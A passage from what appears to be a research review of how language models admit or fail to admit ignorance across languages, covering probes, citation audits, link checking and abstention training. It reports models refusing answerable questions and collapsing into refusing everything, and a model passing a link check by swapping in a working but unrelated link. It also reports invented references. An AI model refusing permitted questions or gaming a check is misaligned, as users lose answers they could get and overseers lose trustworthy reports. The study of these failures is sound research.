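In Lao, the hint hardly helped the smaller model, whose correct responses rose from about one to three out of 147. The model may write Lao too poorly to explain what is wrong with a question, even if its hidden states register the problem. If so, connecting that internal sign to the answer would not be enough, at least for a model of this size.

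### The model's own mistakes

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes on models' own answers. They asked Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions in six languages, had GPT-4.1 models grade the answers, and trained probes to predict which were right. Qwen3 answered 26% of the questions in the first of two sets correctly in English and 12% in Japanese. The table shows how well probes separated its right answers from its wrong ones on that set, measured by AUROC:

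| Language tested | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on English | Probe trained on the language tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The French-trained probe did worst in Japanese, but the Japanese-trained probe had the highest score of all. Qwen3's hidden states therefore contain information about its mistakes in Japanese, but the French-trained probe detected little of it.

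Even that failure occurred in only one model and on one set of questions. In Llama 3.1, the probe trained on French scored 0.77 in Japanese, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on Japanese. A simpler probe, based on the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, scored 0.83 in Japanese on Qwen3's first set of questions but 0.52 on the second. So a single poor score can reflect the choice of probe as much as the language.

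A probe that ranks answers well in a new language can still give misleading percentages. In Llama 3.1, the French-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.77 in Spanish but an expected calibration error of 54%, compared with about 12% for a Spanish-trained probe. A developer could use the French-trained probe to find the most doubtful Spanish answers, but would need some graded Spanish answers to decide how doubtful an answer must be before the model should abstain.

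None of these six languages is low-resource, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect transfer to be worse for languages that are less represented in training. Datta and colleagues' English-trained detectors lost about 22% of their AUROC on questions about capitals even in German, which is closely related to English. The large loss may be partly because the detectors used only the final layer, where hidden states differ more between languages.

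Amharic is the lowest-resource language tested in this way. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, trained a more complex detector on hidden states from many layers of two older models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Its AUROC was about 0.98 in English, 0.95 to 0.96 in French, 0.86 to 0.89 in Bengali and 0.73 to 0.79 in Amharic. They attribute the low Amharic scores to the models' weak grasp of the language, which limits the quality of the hidden states. If they are right, part of the internal sign of ignorance would be missing in Amharic, and developers would have to create it.

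However, Alvi and colleagues supplied right and wrong answers translated from English instead of having the models write them, so the detector may have learned differences between the two sets of text that have little to do with what the model knows. The near-perfect English score makes this more likely. Alvi and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the detector for each language, so the Amharic figure could reflect either a weak sign in the model or poor transfer of the detector between languages.

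### Separate signs for the parts of a reference

A false reference can have a real title and invented authors, so a model may need more than one internal signal of ignorance. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* trained a separate probe on Qwen2.5-32B for each of five parts of a reference: the title, authors, year, venue (such as a journal or conference) and DOI. Each probe distinguished correct from incorrect entries for its own part with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other parts, about as well as guessing.

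The probes therefore found no general sign that a reference was false. This could help explain why models combine correct and invented details. But the probes transferred better between parts in a Mistral model, so the separation varies by model.

The probes also read hidden states from the author names or title that the model had already written. They could help software flag a bad reference, but they don't show that the hidden states indicated ignorance before the model began to write, when it could still have abstained.

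The researchers then looked for neurons, the model's small computing units, whose activity reliably accompanied errors. Out of about 1.8 million neurons, they found 30 to 224 for each part. They switched these neurons off or multiplied their activity by four and had the model write new references. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen neurons.

| Share correct | No change | Error neurons off | Error neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
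|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the error neurons seemed to help with titles and authors, but each figure comes from only about 100 references, so gains of six points could be chance. The drop in correct titles after amplifying the neurons is far too large to be chance. But the control only tested switching neurons off, so amplifying any few hundred neurons might do similar damage.

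The neurons' effects were not limited to one part either. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct years to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it slightly.

The researchers designed these interventions to make references more accurate and did not test whether they made the model decline to answer. All the topics were in computer science, so the study can't show whether the signs are weaker in thinly documented fields.

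### Why a half-familiar name might lead to invention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a mechanism for how a model comes to answer or decline. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a person or a symptom. Their account has four steps:

1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards declining.
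2. If the question contains a familiar name, features for that person or thing also become active.
3. Those features activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones.
4. With the default suppressed, the model answers.

Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated Haiku's "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, it named a sport, apparently at random.

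This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave a famous one that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it responded that it couldn't name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for the Karpathy question, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

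| | Model can recall the fact | Model can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer | Invention |
| Unfamiliar name | Needless abstention | Admission of ignorance |

Requests for sources in a thinly documented field could easily fall into the top right cell. A question about app-based treatment of body dysmorphic disorder may mention a familiar disorder, a leading psychiatry journal and a prominent psychiatrist, even though the model's training data contained few articles on the subject. If the mechanism works this way for references, models should invent them most often when the authors and journals are half-familiar, and less often when they are completely unknown. That pattern would fit the finding that models sometimes decline to answer more readily about invented things than about obscure real ones.

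The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few examples in one older model. The researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to affect the answer, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer the question about Jordan. The researchers regard their account as incomplete.

Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signs of recognition in a base model, which had only been pretrained. Changing these signs also affected whether the chat version of the model declined to answer, which suggests that post-training used an existing ability to recognise names.

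If a model learns to decline questions mainly through post-training in English, this default may be weaker in a language such as Bengali, even when the model recognises that a name is unfamiliar. Alternatively, the model might fail to recognise a famous name in Bengali script and decline needlessly.

Nobody appears to have tested the full mechanism outside English. The closest attempt is a small informal experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, which compares English and Arabic. Gemma 2 2B is a base model that does not decline to answer by default, so the experiment could test only the recognition of names.

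The experimenter added the features that were active for Michael Jordan to a sentence about Michael Batkin. In English, the probability of "basketball" as the next word rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at double strength. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at normal strength but fell to 5.2% at double strength. Features for the Eiffel Tower, however, worked at double strength in Arabic too. The experiment used only three pairs of names in Arabic, so it doesn't show that recognition is generally more fragile there. In English, removing the Jordan features did no more damage than removing the same number of random features, so they may not be specific to recognising Jordan.

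One result illustrates how a model can be familiar with something without knowing the facts about it. The model's top choice for the location of the Eiffel Tower was Paris in English (47%) and Dubai in Arabic (32%).

### Do models use what probes find?

A probe can find information that doesn't affect a model's answer. For example, it might also detect a question's length or script from the hidden states, even if neither influences whether the model declines. So an accurate probe in Lao doesn't prove that the model registers its ignorance in a way that affects its behaviour.

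Researchers can test this by changing the internal sign and seeing what the model writes. Ferrando et al. made a model decline questions about things it knew, and invent details about unknown things when it would otherwise have declined. Anthropic's experiments on Haiku also worked in both directions, though not for every feature. These results largely answer the objection for these models in English.

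The evidence for low-resource languages still comes almost entirely from probes. Kyriakou and colleagues removed layers one group at a time, but only from the probe's input, so their results show what the probe depends on rather than what the model uses. Xiao and colleagues gave hints that changed the question, but they did not directly alter the model's internal sign of ignorance.

A direct test would be to find the features that make a model decline to answer in English, then activate them when the same model is asked in Hausa about an invented person. There is some reason to expect this to work, since earlier research cited in the paper on the Gemma experiment showed that the internal directions behind refusals run parallel across languages. If the model then declined in Hausa, developers would only need to make sure that unfamiliar names activate those features. If it kept inventing details,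 they would also have to build the link between the features and the answer.

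## Does access to search remove the difference?

Search lets models answer more questions correctly and cite real sources, but it does not remove the differences between languages. In a mid-2026 audit of free AI products, ChatGPT gave about four times as many sources for mental-health questions in English as in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. The evidence on admitting ignorance is weaker, because the audit did not count such admissions and the main multilingual test that counted them used models from 2023 and 2024.

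A model with search can look up a source instead of remembering it, but it still has to decide to search, find a suitable page, judge whether the page answers the question, and admit it when no page does. All of this is harder in languages and fields where people have written little. A search in Twi may return only English pages, or none that help. The model may also misread the pages it finds, as models did in Icelandic even when given the right article.

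### More right answers, but no more admissions of ignorance

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 English questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some of these were about the future, some made a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some were too vague ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). When the models could search Wikipedia, they answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without search. But they correctly declined 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

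Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined to answer over 60% of the unanswerable questions without search and 28% with it. The other eight models averaged 53% without search and 50% with it. For most of these models, search added knowledge but hardly changed how often they admitted that a question had no answer.

Part of the problem is that people write about what they know, so only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. When all the relevant evidence suggested that there was no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer. Some of that gap may come from differences in how hard the questions were. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question saying that it had no answer, correct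 abstention rose by less than 4 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked those documents too low. Telling the models that they could abstain had a larger effect, raising correct abstention from 50% to 60% while lowering accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

This matters for thinly documented fields because few pages report that nobody has run a particular trial. A model whose search finds nothing can't easily distinguish a trial that doesn't exist from one the search missed. However, Xie and colleagues did not test such fields, and all their questions were in English.

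### When none of the passages has the answer

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) tested the last two steps in 18 languages with a dataset called NoMIRACL. Native speakers wrote questions after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article. A search system then retrieved up to ten passages from the Wikipedia in the same language. The native speakers judged whether each passage answered the question, and found that for some questions none did.

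The models saw the question and the passages, and had to respond either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". They could therefore make two kinds of error: a false "yes" when no passage had the answer, and a needless "I don't know" when one did. The table shows both error rates for two of the models:

| | Llama 3 8B: false "yes" | Llama 3 8B: needless "I don't know" | Mistral 7B: false "yes" | Mistral 7B: needless "I don't know" |
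|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 42% | 43% | 8% |
| Chinese | 64% | 6% | 45% | 13% |
| Swahili | 4% | 81% | 15% | 58% |
| Yoruba | 2% | 92% | 24% | 50% |

Across all the models, the lowest rates of false "yes" were in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3's low rate in Yoruba came from declining nearly every question, so low rates don't by themselves show that models are more honest in low-resource languages. In Yoruba, it said "yes" to 8% of the questions whose answer was in the passages and 2% of those whose answer wasn't, compared with 58% and 19% in English. It was much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart in Yoruba than in English.

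Thakur and colleagues suggest that searching a small Wikipedia returns passages that are obviously off the subject and so easy to reject. That could explain why the models gave few false answers, but not why they refused needlessly so often. The test itself may have caused some of the refusals, because the researchers cut each passage to its first 375 tokens. A Yoruba passage usually takes more tokens than an English one, so it would lose more of its text, sometimes including the answer.

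Scarce text does not always make a model cautious, either. GPT-3.5 gave a false "yes" to 25% of the unanswerable questions in Swahili and 95% in Bengali. GPT-4 also almost never declined to write a biography in Bengali. The balance between the two errors also depends on the prompt. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt cut Mistral's needless refusals from 26% to 10%, averaged over all the languages, but raised its false answers from 40% to 56%.

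All these models are now old, but newer systems still face the same trade-off. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a search system for English and French that declined all 10 unanswerable questions in a test, but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones. *MARO* (2026) cites research from the same year in which models that answer from supplied documents were often either overconfident or overcautious.

### Seven languages, three products

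*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in June and July 2026. The researchers asked 20 mental-health questions in English and repeated three of them in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi. Those three were about how doctors diagnose depression, where to get help with suicidal thoughts, and which sources on mental health are most trustworthy. The researchers asked each question five times as written and five times with a request to list sources, so the three shared questions produced 30 answers per product in each language.

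ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi. It gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, even though Japanese has plenty of text online. AI Overview gave none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so a gap between languages is not inevitable, at least in the number of links.

Answers without sources explain only part of ChatGPT's gap, since its other Twi answers still average only about 6.4 sources. The averages may exaggerate the typical difference, though, because a few of ChatGPT's English answers had very long lists of links. The true share of answers without sources may also be higher than reported, because the researchers told their volunteers to repeat any question that returned none, up to five times.

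Giving no source can be honest if the model says it searched and found nothing. It is less helpful when the model answers from memory, and a second test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests this is common. They sent the same questions to models through the three companies' developer services. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini could choose whether to search, and did so for only half the prompts. When it didn't search, it still wrote substantive answers, averaging over 1,300 characters, with no sources.

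We can work out from the published rates how the choice to search varied with language:

| GPT-5.4 mini searched the web | English | Six other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19% | about 4% |
| Question with a request for sources | 99% | about 77% |

The comparison is rough because the English figures cover all 20 questions and those for other languages cover only three. It still suggests that a model can fail by not searching at all. Users can fix much of this by asking for sources, though less reliably outside English.

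### Real but unsuitable sources

Even a source that exists may be of little use to the person asking. Nguyen and colleagues used web addresses to estimate the share of links that led to pages in the user's language or on a national website of a country where people speak it. The share was 78% in Japanese, 46% in Spanish, 43% in Ukrainian, 38% in Twi, 36% in Hindi and about 25% in Nepali. Twi's share was higher than Hindi's even though Hindi has far more text online, so the amount of text does not fully explain the differences. The researchers think the supply of authoritative health pages matters more. Many of the Spanish links led to translated pages on US government sites, which may not help someone in Colombia find a crisis line.

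A few links were plainly wrong. A question about anxiety drugs produced Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise next to a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. A Hindi question about diagnosing depression produced tickets for the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because psychiatrists use the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale.

The audit can't show whether the products invented more sources in Twi, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check that links worked or that pages supported the answers. The audit also used only three questions per language, and their wording may have affected the results. The Spanish question about suicidal thoughts, for instance, is ungrammatical. All the volunteers were in the United States, which may have steered the products towards American pages.

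### Models cite English documents more reliably

Even when a search finds a good page in a low-resource language, the model may not cite it. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested this with six open models as follows:

1. They took English questions, each with a set of relevant English documents, and had OpenAI's o3 write short reports citing them.
2. They kept 792 sentences that clearly matched the one document cited.
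3. They gave each model the question, the documents and a sentence from the report, stopping just before the citation.
4. They checked whether the model's next token was the number of the right document.
5. They repeated this with only the cited document translated into another language.

The content stayed the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the language of the document or the quality of the translation.

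| Correct document cited | English | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 60% | 49% | 27% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 52% | 41% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 80% | 78% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 76% | 69% | 67% |

Every model did best when the document was in English. On average, accuracy was 8 points lower in Spanish, 18 points lower in Bengali and 24 points lower in Swahili. The gap was usually smaller in larger models.

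Ki and colleagues call this a preference for English, but the models may just read Swahili less well. Machine translation might also add errors, though the researchers found no meaningful link between translation quality and the size of the effect. When the question was in a language other than English, the models tended to do best with a cited document in that language. Asking in Swahili may therefore give someone a better chance of seeing Swahili sources than asking the same question in English.

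In a further test, each model had one relevant and one irrelevant document. The models chose the relevant one less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English than when both were in English. The same problem can arise when someone asks in English about a subject documented mainly in Swahili. The search may return one useful Swahili page among many loosely related English ones, and the model may then cite an English page that doesn't answer the question, though the citation looks sound because the page exists.

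### Links that do not exist

Models with search can still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in response to research questions in English and Chinese. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of links were invented by this measure, and 5% to 18% were dead for any reason.

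The ten systems included two research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Together, the agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems had. So repeated searching doesn't by itself make a system invent more links.

To compare fields, the researchers put 2,177 English questions from experts to three models and collected 168,021 links. The table shows the share that were dead in five of the 32 fields:

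| | Theology | Classical studies | Medicine | Engineering | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 17.4% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.7% | 13.8% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| All three models | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

These rates do not follow the size of each field's literature. Medicine has one of the largest literatures of any field and some of the worst results. Engineering has one of the lowest rates, although structural engineering had the highest failure rate in Naser's test without search.

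The figures by field are also poor evidence that models invent links, because they include pages that once existed, and medical sites often move or replace their pages. The links came from the records that the companies' search tools return, so many of the dead ones are probably outdated search results rather than addresses a model made up.

### How much automatic checking repairs

The same researchers built a small program that tests whether a link works and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links on 435 of the expert questions. The share of links that the program confirmed as dead fell sharply:

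| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites block automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of such links from the earlier test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same is true here, another 1% to 2% of all links would be dead, and the improvement would still be large.

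Checking works only if the model acts on the result. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. A model can also pass the check by replacing an invented link with a working one that has little to do with the claim.

Checking references against a database of publications has similar limits:

| Problem | What a database check does |
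|---|---|
| Invented work | Usually catches it |
| Real work with wrong details | Catches it if the database records those details |
| Real work that doesn't support the claim | Misses it |
| Real work missing from the database | Wrongly flags it |
| Confident answer with no source | Has nothing to check |

A checker has to read the source to catch unsupported claims. The paper on dead links cites a study in which such checkers were almost always right when they could open the source, but only 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall.

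Wrong flags are the main risk for thinly documented fields and low-resource languages, because databases may omit local journals, theses and government reports. Suppose a model gives 100 references in each of two literatures, and 10 in each are invented. The coverage figures here are made up:

| | Well-covered literature | Poorly covered literature |
|---|---|---|
| Real works cited | 90 | 90 |
| Share of real works in the database | 98% | 60% |
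| Real works wrongly flagged | 2 | 36 |
| Invented works flagged | 10 | 10 |
| All flagged references | 12 | 46 |

Most flagged references are invented in the well-covered literature, but more than three-quarters are real in the less-covered one. A researcher who counted every flag as a fabrication would report rates of 12% and 46% for a model that invents references equally often in both. This kind of error can be large. Naser found that nearly all the rechecked near-misses were real works.

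If a model dropped every flagged reference, it would also remove 36 real works from the poorly covered literature, and its answers would rely even more on English sources. A safer design would label these references "not found" and name the database searched. The model could then try a national library catalogue or a local index, and a reader who knows the field could check any references it still couldn't find.

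## Can training make admissions of ignorance consistent?

Training can make a model admit ignorance much more often, but not evenly. One of the better methods cut a model's guess rate on all four sets of English questions tested, but the rate was still three times as high on one set as on another. The evidence about languages that the training leaves out is mostly indirect, but it suggests that developers can't rely on English examples carrying over to low-resource languages and should include those languages in the training.

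### What consistency means

A model that knows less in one language should abstain more in it. Suppose a model can answer 700 of 1,000 questions in English and 300 in Hausa. If its developer required 300 abstentions in each language, the model could abstain on all 300 questions it can't answer in English, but it would still guess on 400 of the 700 (57%) it can't answer in Hausa. If it instead guessed on 20% of the questions it can't answer in each language, it would abstain on 240 in English and 560 in Hausa.

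The model should also be equally well calibrated in both languages, and it shouldn't decline many questions it can answer.

### Why one threshold fails

The simplest policy is to have the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This breaks down if the model is underconfident in one language and overconfident in another. Suppose a developer wants answers only when the model has at least a 75% chance of being right, and the model faces 1,000 questions in each of two languages:

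| Actual chance of being right | Questions | Confidence in language A | Confidence in language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 70% | 97% |
| 50% | 300 | 35% | 80% |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 45% |

In both languages, the model should answer the 400 questions in the top row and decline the rest. With a threshold of 75%, it declines all 1,000 questions in language A, withholding 360 right answers. In language B, it answers 700 questions and gets 190 wrong, instead of the 40 it would get wrong by answering only the top row. No other single threshold works either, because it would have to be 70% or lower to let through the top row in A and above 80% to block the middle row in B. With separate thresholds, such as 50% in A and 90% in B, the model answers only the top row in both languages.

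The figures above are made up, but a single model can have both faults. On exam questions, for example, Llama 3 is badly underconfident in Japanese and slightly overconfident in Yoruba.

Setting a separate threshold for each language requires graded answers in that language. To estimate the model's accuracy near the threshold to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 290 graded answers with confidence scores near it. If one answer in five has such a score, the developer must grade about 1,450 answers per language. At the roughly $3 per long answer that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues paid, this costs about $4,400 per language each time the model changes. A large developer could afford that for a hundred languages, if it could find the graders. Correcting the confidence scores, as LACE does, also requires labelled questions in each language.

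Fields are harder to handle this way than languages. Software can detect the language of a question, but there is no agreed list of fields, and one question may belong to several.

### Refusal tuning

Another approach is to train the model on examples of when to say "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, describe a common version, which they use as a baseline:

1. Take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one 256 times.
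2. Label a question "unknown" if all 256 answers are wrong.
3. Replace the correct answer to each unknown question with "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on all the questions.

This is a lenient standard, since one lucky answer in 256 makes a question count as known. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that the original method, R-Tuning, instead keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model answered correctly before training.

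In both versions, the labels describe what one model can answer in one language. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 questions in English and translates the examples into Hausa. The model's real abilities might be:

| | Right in Hausa | Wrong in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 320 | 380 |
| Wrong in English | 30 | 270 |

The model can't answer 650 of the questions in Hausa, but the translated examples train it to answer 380 of them (58%) anyway. They also train it to decline 30 questions, perhaps about local history, that it could have answered. This mismatch is realistic, since even Gemini 2.0 Pro, when asked in one language, could produce only 65% of the facts it knew in another.

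The 380 mislabelled examples contain the right answers, so the model may learn those facts in Hausa. But they also teach it to answer when it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues suspect this is why ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful. Its share of wrong answers rose from 53% to 75%, averaged over four sets of questions.

A developer can avoid the mismatch by repeating the first two steps in every language, but this creates a different risk. If the model can answer only 5% of the Hausa questions, "I don't know" will be the answer in 95% of the Hausa examples, and the easiest pattern to learn is to decline every question in Hausa. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes more generally that this kind of training can leave a model either declining too many questions or making up too many answers.

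### Checking answers in other languages

A system can also use a model's knowledge of several languages to decide when the model should abstain, without training it. Feng and colleagues introduced an early version in 2024. According to *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the model in that version proposes an answer, comments on it in several related languages, and uses the comments to judge whether the answer is true. If it judges the answer false, it abstains.

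The comments can be wrong too, so Sun and colleagues added a check. The model judges its answer three times without comments and three times with them. If the comments shift its verdicts less than the original verdicts differ from a coin toss, the method ignores the comments. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote across all the languages. The table shows how often GPT-4o made the right decision on translated exam questions, meaning that it answered when its answer was right and abstained when it was wrong:

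| Right decisions | Italian | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Kannada | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 83.0% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 67.1% | 66.0% |

The check helped most in Telugu and Kannada, the two weakest languages in the table, though differences of two or three points could be chance. The measure also doesn't show how cautious the model was. A model that would get 83% of the Italian questions right would score 83% by answering all of them, and one that would get 34% of the Telugu questions right would score 66% by answering none.

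Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, looks for agreement between answers instead. The system translates a multiple-choice question into a group of other languages, puts each version to the model and translates the answers back. It picks the answer that most resembles the others and abstains if they don't agree with it closely enough. Duwal tested this on 200 questions in each of six languages:

| | Best score without the method | Best score with it | Change |
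|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 24.5% | 42.0% | +71% |
| Indonesian | 43.5% | 52.8% | +21% |
| Swahili | 28.5% | 34.2% | +20% |
| English | 62.0% | 71.6% | +16% |
| Japanese | 51.5% | 45.5% | −12% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 29.4% | −25% |

The large gain in Bengali is a 71% rise in Duwal's score, which doesn't mean 71% more right answers. The score adds right answers to correct abstentions and multiplies the total by the share of questions answered. A model that gets 24.5% right could raise its score to about 28% by abstaining at random on a quarter of the questions. It could reach 39%, with no more right answers, by abstaining only on questions it would get wrong. The scores with the method are also the best of 15 combinations of model and language group, while those without it are the best of five models.

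Duwal attributes the loss in Yoruba to poor translation. On a standard scale of translation quality, the system scored 26.6 when translating Yoruba into English, compared with 48.1 for Swahili. So the method can fail for the speakers who most need it. Agreement between languages is also a poor test of local knowledge, because if a model knows a fact only in Yoruba, its wrong answers in six other languages will outnumber the right one.

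### Rewards for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and the training makes higher-scoring ones more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence with each answer and score both together:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

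| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The model does best by stating 30%. In general, if the answer has probability p of being right,

expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model scores best by reporting its confidence accurately. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong and reporting low confidence in it.

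Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that each came with eight paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets:

| Expected calibration error | Same kind of question | Six other datasets |
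|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Trained only to be right | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Trained with the confidence reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the original task was about the same with either reward (62% and 63%). The better calibration partly carried over to the other datasets, where training only for correctness had made calibration worse. But an average calibration error of 21 points is still large. A confidence threshold that worked well on the training task could accept many wrong answers on another task, even in the same language.

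### Rewards for abstaining

Wei and colleagues use a simpler reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident, as with the net score on AA-Omniscience.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one English dataset, CRAG, and tested them without search on that and three others. Their results give these average guess rates:

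| | Llama: right answers | Llama: guess rate | Qwen: right answers | Qwen: guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 78% | 23% | 79% |
| Refusal tuning | 20% | 42% | 10% | 13% |
| Abstention scored like a wrong answer | 37% | 100% | 29% | 99% |
| Abstention scored between right and wrong | 31% | 30% | 19% | 16% |

Training that scored an abstention the same as a wrong answer eliminated almost all admissions of ignorance, which is good experimental evidence that incentives explain why models guess. Scoring an abstention between a right and a wrong answer cut Llama's guess rate by more than half while keeping nearly all its right answers. Refusal tuning made Qwen slightly more cautious still, but eliminated more than half its right answers.

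*TIAR* (2026) criticises this reward for treating every question as equally difficult. It proposes a reward for abstaining that ranges from +1, when all the model's sampled answers are wrong, to −1, when all are right. The break-even point is still 50%, but the model now loses points for declining a question it can answer.

That could matter for low-resource languages, because a fixed reward can push a model into refusing everything. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on questions it knows and 5% on the rest. It knows 700 of 1,000 questions in English and 200 in Hausa:

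| Total score | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | +360 | −540 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only what it knows | +630 | +180 |

A model that answers every question would lose points in English if it switched to declining every question. In Hausa, the same switch would gain it 540 points, although it would do better still by choosing which questions to decline.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how training can leave a model stuck refusing to answer every question. The same internal settings affect the model's willingness to answer many questions, so losing points on hard ones also makes it less willing to answer easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it gets little evidence that some answers would earn points. Developers usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the original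 model, but this penalty also does less to pull the model back as answers become rare.

In their experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters started declining questions it could still solve after only ten training steps. A larger model, trained once, later began answering again. *KARL* (2026) also reports that fixed rewards of this kind caused heavy abstention early in training, which further training didn't reverse.

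Harsher penalties for wrong answers may not have the intended effect either. A common training method rescales each reward by comparing it with the rewards for other responses to the same question. Che and colleagues show that when answers become rare, this rescaling makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5, so that the model answers only when it is more than 82% confident, would then get a threshold of 50%.

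They propose making the model always answer and state its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. This would also let a developer choose a different threshold for each language without retraining. The idea that the collapse could happen in Hausa and not in English is a conjecture, but it is a good reason to check each language during training instead of watching the average score.

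### Moving knowledge between languages

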